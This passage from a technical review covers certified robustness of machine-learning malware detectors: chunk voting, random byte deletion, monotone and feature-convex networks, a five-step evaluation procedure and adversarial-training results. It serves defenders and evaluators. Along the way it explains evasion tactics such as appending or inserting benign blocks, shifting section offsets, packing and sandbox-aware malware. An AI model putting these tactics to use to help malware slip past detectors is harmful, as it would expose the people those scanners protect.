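*Case Study* (2024) deals more directly with differences in feature scale. It applies formal verification, which computes bounds on a network's output, to malware classifiers, and finds that feature ranges differ so much that each type of feature needs its own size of change. One byte of file size is then not treated as equivalent to one unit of every other feature. To protect files, the chosen ranges would still have to include every feature change that a real edit can cause.

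### Feature-convex networks on byte images

The one-sided certificates of Pfrommer and colleagues apply more directly to files when the features are the bytes themselves. To make the malice score convex, they rule out negative weights between layers but let the weights on the original input be positive or negative. Unlike in a monotone network, the score can therefore fall as an input rises, so the certificate can cover both increases and decreases in the input.

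For bytes they measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in all the inputs. The certified radius is then

r = g(x) / max |∂g/∂xᵢ|,

the score divided by its steepest slope in any single input. If the score is 2 and no input has a slope steeper than 0.01, the radius is 200. This rule suits large inputs well, because a network that reads many bytes tends to depend less on any one of them.

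Pfrommer and colleagues tested the network on programs drawn as 512 by 512 pixel greyscale pictures, with one byte per pixel. They rescaled the brightness to lie between 0 and 1, so changing one byte moves the picture by at most 1. A radius of 200 therefore covers any replacement of up to 199 bytes, anywhere in the file. This argument meets the condition for protecting files, but it depends on each pixel holding exactly one byte. If software resizes a file's picture to fit, one byte may affect several pixels.

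Inserting one byte in front of 60,000 random-looking ones, however, moves the picture by about 20,000, because two random bytes differ by a third of the full range on average. Pfrommer and colleagues call the byte certificate mainly illustrative, because even reordering unrelated instructions can move the picture a long way.

The networks' radii were about a hundred times as large as those of the smoothing methods used for comparison. Computing a radius took 0.003 seconds per file, against nearly two minutes for Gaussian smoothing. But the task was to distinguish one malware family, Allaple.A, from the rest of the Malimg collection, which has 9,339 pictures from 25 families and, according to *Case Study*, contains only malware. A missed file here is one that the network assigns to a different malware family. The results do not show how well such a network separates malware from benign programs,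 or at what false positive rate.

### Android apps and records of behaviour

Researchers usually test Android detectors by attacking them. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which detectors first had to keep their false positive rate at or below 1%. In one track, an attacker then changed up to 100 of as many as 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, and the detector that still caught the most malware won. A second track altered the apps themselves rather than their feature vectors, again changing at most 100 features. The scores measure how detectors did against these attacks and don't guarantee how they would do against others.

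A certificate for 100 changed features would be stronger evidence, but it would not guarantee robustness to 100 edits to an app, because transplanted code adds side-effect features too. If each piece of code switched on ten features, the certificate would cover only ten pieces. A distance that counted inserted pieces, as the subtree distance counts branches, would describe the attacker better, but no published Android detector appears to be certified this way. The guarantee for MalSets, the monotone Android detector by Herzog and colleagues, covers only added strings.

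Records of a running program's behaviour pose a similar problem. Huang and colleagues propose randomly deleting API calls, which would give a radius measured in recorded calls. A single call inserted into a loop that runs 10,000 times adds 10,000 entries to the record. A radius of a few dozen would not cover that change, although it would cover the 27 extra calls that Digregorio and colleagues used on average to evade one behavioural detector. A defender can limit the length of the record, but the attacker's calls may then fill it before the program does anything harmful.

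## Judging what a guarantee is worth in use

A certificate can be valid and still cover none of the attacks a scanner will face. The detector may also raise too many false alarms to be usable. Someone choosing a certified detector can check for both problems in five steps. The first needs only a description of the method, the second needs the software, and the other three need large collections of files, so it makes sense to do them in that order and stop if the detector fails one.

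### 1. Translate the region into bytes and file parts

The first step is to write down which changes to a real file the certified region covers: how many bytes, in which parts of the file, and whether the attacker may overwrite, insert or delete them. A detector fails this step if its developer can state the radius only as a distance between feature vectors, or if ordinary attack tools always produce files outside the region.

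The table shows when each of three detectors could be certified against four ways of altering a 1 MB malicious program. The first detector takes a vote over 512-byte chunks, as Gibert and colleagues do, which gives 2,048 votes. The second deletes 99.5% of the bytes from each copy of the file, the rate that Huang and colleagues prefer, and flags the file if half the copies are classified as malicious. The third is monotone.

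| Change | Window voting | Random deletion | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered byte edits | if all of them overwrite and 1,124 chunks vote malicious | if 89.4% of copies vote malicious | if no edit lowers a feature |
| 50 KB appended | if 1,075 chunks vote malicious | no | if added data lowers no feature |
| 50 KB inserted near the start | if the block lies outside the sections and 1,076 chunks vote malicious | no | if the insertion lowers no feature |
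| Packing | no | no | if it uses only features that packing cannot lower |

Overwriting one byte can change the vote of only one chunk. Each vote that changes from malicious to benign reduces the malicious lead by two, so overwriting 100 bytes in different chunks can erase a lead of 200 votes, such as 1,124 to 924. If an edit inserts or deletes a byte inside a section, the rest of the section shifts and the certificate no longer applies. The DRSM detector of Saha and colleagues has at most 24 windows, so 100 scattered edits can reach all of them.

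The 50 KB block fills 100 chunks, which may all vote benign. Appending the block may also change the file's last chunk, so the detector needs a lead of 102. Inserting it between the headers and the first section requires changing the headers, which often fill two chunks, so the detector then needs a lead of 104. DRSM's certificate does not cover this insertion.

Random deletion covers any mixture of 100 edits, because all 100 edited positions are missing from 60.6% of the copies (0.995^100), but its radius at this setting cannot exceed 138 bytes. To cover 51,200 inserted bytes, random deletion would have to keep only about 14 bytes of the program in each copy.

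If adding data to a file cannot lower the monotone detector's feature values, the size and position of the block don't matter. Scattered edits are riskier because overwriting the name of an imported function can lower a feature count. Packing can lower nearly all such counts.

### 2. Check the software against the proof

A proof applies only to the detector it describes, and a small difference in the software can void the guarantee. Gibert and colleagues, for example, deleted only 3% of the bytes when they tested random deletion, and at that rate the certified radius is zero even if the detector classifies every altered copy of a file as malicious. They also report that the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public evasion competition was faulty because its developers had trained it with a softmax layer.

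The software that reads the file can also undermine the guarantee. The section table gives the position in the file where each section starts, and Windows normally rounds this number down to a multiple of 512. If a chunk-voting detector uses the number without rounding it, an attacker can raise it by 16, which changes one byte and leaves the program working. The detector then starts every chunk of that section 16 bytes later, so all the votes from the section may change, although the certificate allowed for only one or two changed votes.

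The check must also include everything the scanner does before it runs the model. If the scanner skips files larger than 100 MB to save time, an attacker can evade detection by appending enough data, even if the detector has an unlimited certificate.

To test the guarantee, the evaluator makes many altered versions of certified malicious files, keeping each within its certified region, and runs them through the complete scanner. The altered files don't have to work as programs, so the test needs no sandbox. They should include extreme cases, such as a block placed to overlap as many chunks as possible.

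One benign verdict refutes a certificate based on an exact vote. With random deletion, Huang and colleagues accept a 5% chance that a certificate is wrong, so the evaluator should repeat a failed vote with fresh copies. If more than about one certified file in twenty still fails, the software or the proof probably has a mistake.

### 3. Measure certified detection on malware alone

The most useful single figure is the certified detection rate, which is the share of all malicious test files that the detector both flags and certifies against a stated change. The threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at a fixed low value. The total includes malicious files that the detector misses, abstains on or cannot read.

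Suppose a company scans a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones a day, and its detector catches 950 of the malicious ones. For the last column, suppose also that an analyst spends five minutes on each false alarm and works eight hours a day.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 49% | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9% | 104 |
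| 5% | 50,000 | 2% | 521 |

Accuracy on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, hides differences in false positive rate. A detector that catches 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 5% has an accuracy of 95%. One that catches 90% with a false positive rate of 0.1% has almost the same accuracy, 94.95%, but the first detector raises 50 times as many false alarms.

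Certified accuracy on such a set can mislead even more. A certified accuracy of 50% could mean that every benign file has a certificate and no malicious file does, in which case the defence would be worthless against evasion. The 91% that Huang and colleagues report at 128 bytes also combines both classes. They set the false positive rate at 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day in the example.

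The evaluator must compute the certificates at the threshold the product will use. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms leaves each malicious verdict with a smaller margin, so some files lose their certificates even though the detector still flags them. A detector fails this step if its certified detection rate falls sharply when the false positive rate is lowered from 1% to 0.1%. A developer who reports only accuracy or AUC has not shown whether that happens.

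Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes many benign programs, which are hard to obtain because copyright limits sharing. Saha and colleagues set aside 15% of their public collection for testing. This included about 2,300 benign files, so a 0.1% rate would mean two or three were wrongly flagged. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.13%. Gimenez and colleagues gathered their benign programs from a standard Windows installation and from online repositories such as Chocolatey.

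Public repositories also contain few of the internal or specialised programs that a company runs. A company can estimate a detector's false alarms better by testing it on the company's own computers than on any public collection, and it can do this without publishing anything.

### 4. Attack the detector inside and outside the region

Attacks inside the region should never succeed against certified files, apart from the small error that random sampling allows. They may succeed against other files, so the evaluator has to record which files had certificates before the attack. A successful attack on a certified file means a mistake got through the second step.

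The evaluator can test changes larger than the certified radius, increasing their size gradually and plotting how much malware the detector still catches. If detection drops sharply just past the radius, an attacker can evade the detector with changes only slightly larger than those the certificate covers.

The attacks should also target each detector's known weaknesses, which general-purpose attacks may miss. Window voting and random deletion are vulnerable to added benign code, and a monotone detector is vulnerable to packing or hidden imports.

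A low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness if the attack stopped early. The genetic algorithm that Gibert and colleagues used kept ten candidate files and ran for at most 50 steps, or roughly 500 queries for each piece of malware. An attacker with a copy of the detector can continue for days. One sign of a weak attack is that a simpler method does better, as happened when Huang and colleagues added benign sections.

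The measured evasion rate also depends on how researchers count successes. Huang and colleagues attack each file five times and count it as evading detection if any attempt succeeds. This is realistic because an attacker can discard the failures. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 23% of files would evade detection within five attempts, even though the average success rate per attempt would still be 5%.

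### 5. Repeat the measurements on newer files

A file's certificate remains valid as long as the detector stays the same. However, malware authors write new programs, and the detector may catch or certify fewer of them. Retraining can help, but it creates a new detector, so the evaluator must recompute all certificates.

A realistic test trains the detector on files up to a certain date and sets the threshold on benign files from the following month. It then measures false positives and certified detection in each later month, with the detector and threshold unchanged. Splitting the files at random would make the test too easy, because close variants of the same malware would end up in both the training and test data.

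When a detector starts to fail, its false positive rate rises, its certified detection rate falls, or both. For example, the false positive rate of Incer and colleagues' monotone detector rose from 1.0% to 4.6% in 15 months. With a million benign files a day, that would mean 46,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000. Certificates do not reveal this kind of failure, because they cover altered copies of known files.

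*EMBER2024*, by Joyce and colleagues, provides newer data for such tests. It covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and includes a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect. Those files are a good test of whether a certified detector adds anything to existing products. The dataset contains extracted features and file hashes but not the programs. An evaluator can test a monotone detector directly on those features, but has to obtain the files to test window voting or random deletion.

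### Adversarial training

The main alternative to a certified detector is one trained adversarially, which means altered malware is added to its training data. This training gives no proof of robustness, but the detector may stop more real attacks than one with a small certified region. A buyer should therefore run the same tests on both, covering false positives, attacks and newer files.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained MalConv using three attacks. One moves instructions and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, another replaces instructions with equivalents, and the third appends computed bytes. Each training batch contained four original files and four altered to mislead the current version of the network.

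Producing the altered files was the main obstacle. With earlier software, one pass through the training data with the replacement attack would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues sped up the software, limited the two attacks on instructions to ten rounds, and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on thirteen servers. A pass then took one to ten days.

The test used 100 malicious files and gave each attack up to 200 rounds. A file counted as evading detection if its score fell below the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. The table compares the original network with one trained on all three attacks.

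| | Original MalConv | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaded by moving instructions | 90% | 14% |
| Evaded by replacing instructions | 26% | 13% |
| Evaded by appending bytes | 84% | 21% |
| Unaltered malware detected | 96.1% | 91.2% |

Training on a single attack gave better protection against moved or replaced instructions, with evasion rates as low as 5% and 6%. Training on random changes of the same kinds helped much less. For example, the corresponding attack still succeeded 78% of the time against a detector trained on randomly moved instructions.

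The network trained on all three attacks missed 8.8% of unaltered malware, more than twice as much as the original network. Training on a stronger version of the appending attack reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17%. It also made the appending attacks more successful, because the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate had risen and was easier to get below.

Lucas and colleagues also tested changes absent from the training, such as renaming or adding sections and breaking the checksum. The network trained on all three attacks caught an average of 49% of the malware altered in these ways, compared with 23% for the original network. The altered files used in training were all unpacked 32-bit programs that a disassembler could read.

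Random deletion did worse on the same collection of programs, VTFeed. With 97% of bytes deleted, it caught about 85% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and an attack that moved instructions defeated it for 74.5% of files. The attack tests differed, and Huang and colleagues used the stricter any-of-five count, but the gap is large. In exchange, random deletion offered a certificate covering changes of at most 22 bytes.

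In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the earlier network on all three attacks took about 174 days of processor time. Their newer method, GreedyBlock-training, changes bytes in the training files without keeping the programs working, so it needs no disassembler or careful editing. They report that it used 91% less computation on average and produced detectors that were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files. It could reduce the success of the strongest attack from a worst case of 100% to less than 20%, while the detector still caught over 95% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

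A model can predict a detector's robustness from quick measurements, such as how sharply the detector's score changes with the input. Its predictions correlated closely with the results of full attacks (r of at least 0.90), which helps developers choose which detectors to test first. But the model was trained on particular attacks, so it may be wrong about new ones.

A defender can also combine adversarial training with random deletion, whose proof holds for any base classifier.

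### Many queries per file

Voting takes more computing than a single classification, and how much more varies greatly between methods. At the speeds their developers measured, one processor would take about 15 hours to scan a million files with chunk voting, compared with under four hours with plain MalConv. With random deletion, certifying each file took about 17 seconds, so certifying a million files a day would take almost 200 machines like the one used. Gibert and colleagues consider random smoothing too slow for real-time detection.

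A working scanner can avoid much of this computation. It needs only a verdict on each file, since certificates can be computed during evaluation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the verdict and another 4,000 for the certificate. If running time is proportional to the number of copies, verdicts alone would need about 40 machines. The guarantee still applies because it comes from the vote on the original malware, which the scanner may never receive. A monotone detector needs no extra queries.

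### Signatures and sandboxes

Antivirus products combine several kinds of detection, so a certified model doesn't have to examine every file. Signatures and a list of known files can classify most files with little computation. The certified model can then examine the rest, and a sandbox can run packed programs and others whose content reveals little.

How a product combines its components' verdicts determines whether the certified model's guarantee still holds. If the product blocks every file that any component flags, the guarantee applies to the whole product, but the false alarms add up. Three components with a false positive rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 0.3% of benign files, or 3,000 a day in the earlier example.

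If another component can overrule the certified model, the guarantee no longer holds for the product. For example, a product might send flagged files to a sandbox and release those that do nothing harmful there. Malware that detects the sandbox and stays inactive would get through, even though the certified model flagged it. The product may need this second check to keep false alarms low, but the developer should not advertise the model's certificate as a guarantee for the product.

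### Certification as an audit

"Certification" can also mean that an assessor has examined a system and found that it meets stated requirements. *Certifying Accuracy, Privacy, and Robustness of ML-Based Malware Detection* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense and proposes a certification scheme for detectors that observe running programs.

An audit can cover things that a proof about a file does not, such as how much private data a detector collects. It can also include the five steps above. But an auditor's attack tests are not a proof, so a buyer who is offered a "certified" detector should ask whether a proof exists and which changes to a file it covers.

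### Use in antivirus products

Microsoft announced in 2019 that it had added monotone models to its Defender antivirus product to counter attackers who add benign features to malware. A customer cannot tell how far the models' guarantee extends without knowing which features they use and whether attackers can lower the values of those features. The papers on window voting and random deletion by Saha, Gibert, Huang and their colleagues describe experiments on collected files and mention no use in a commercial product.
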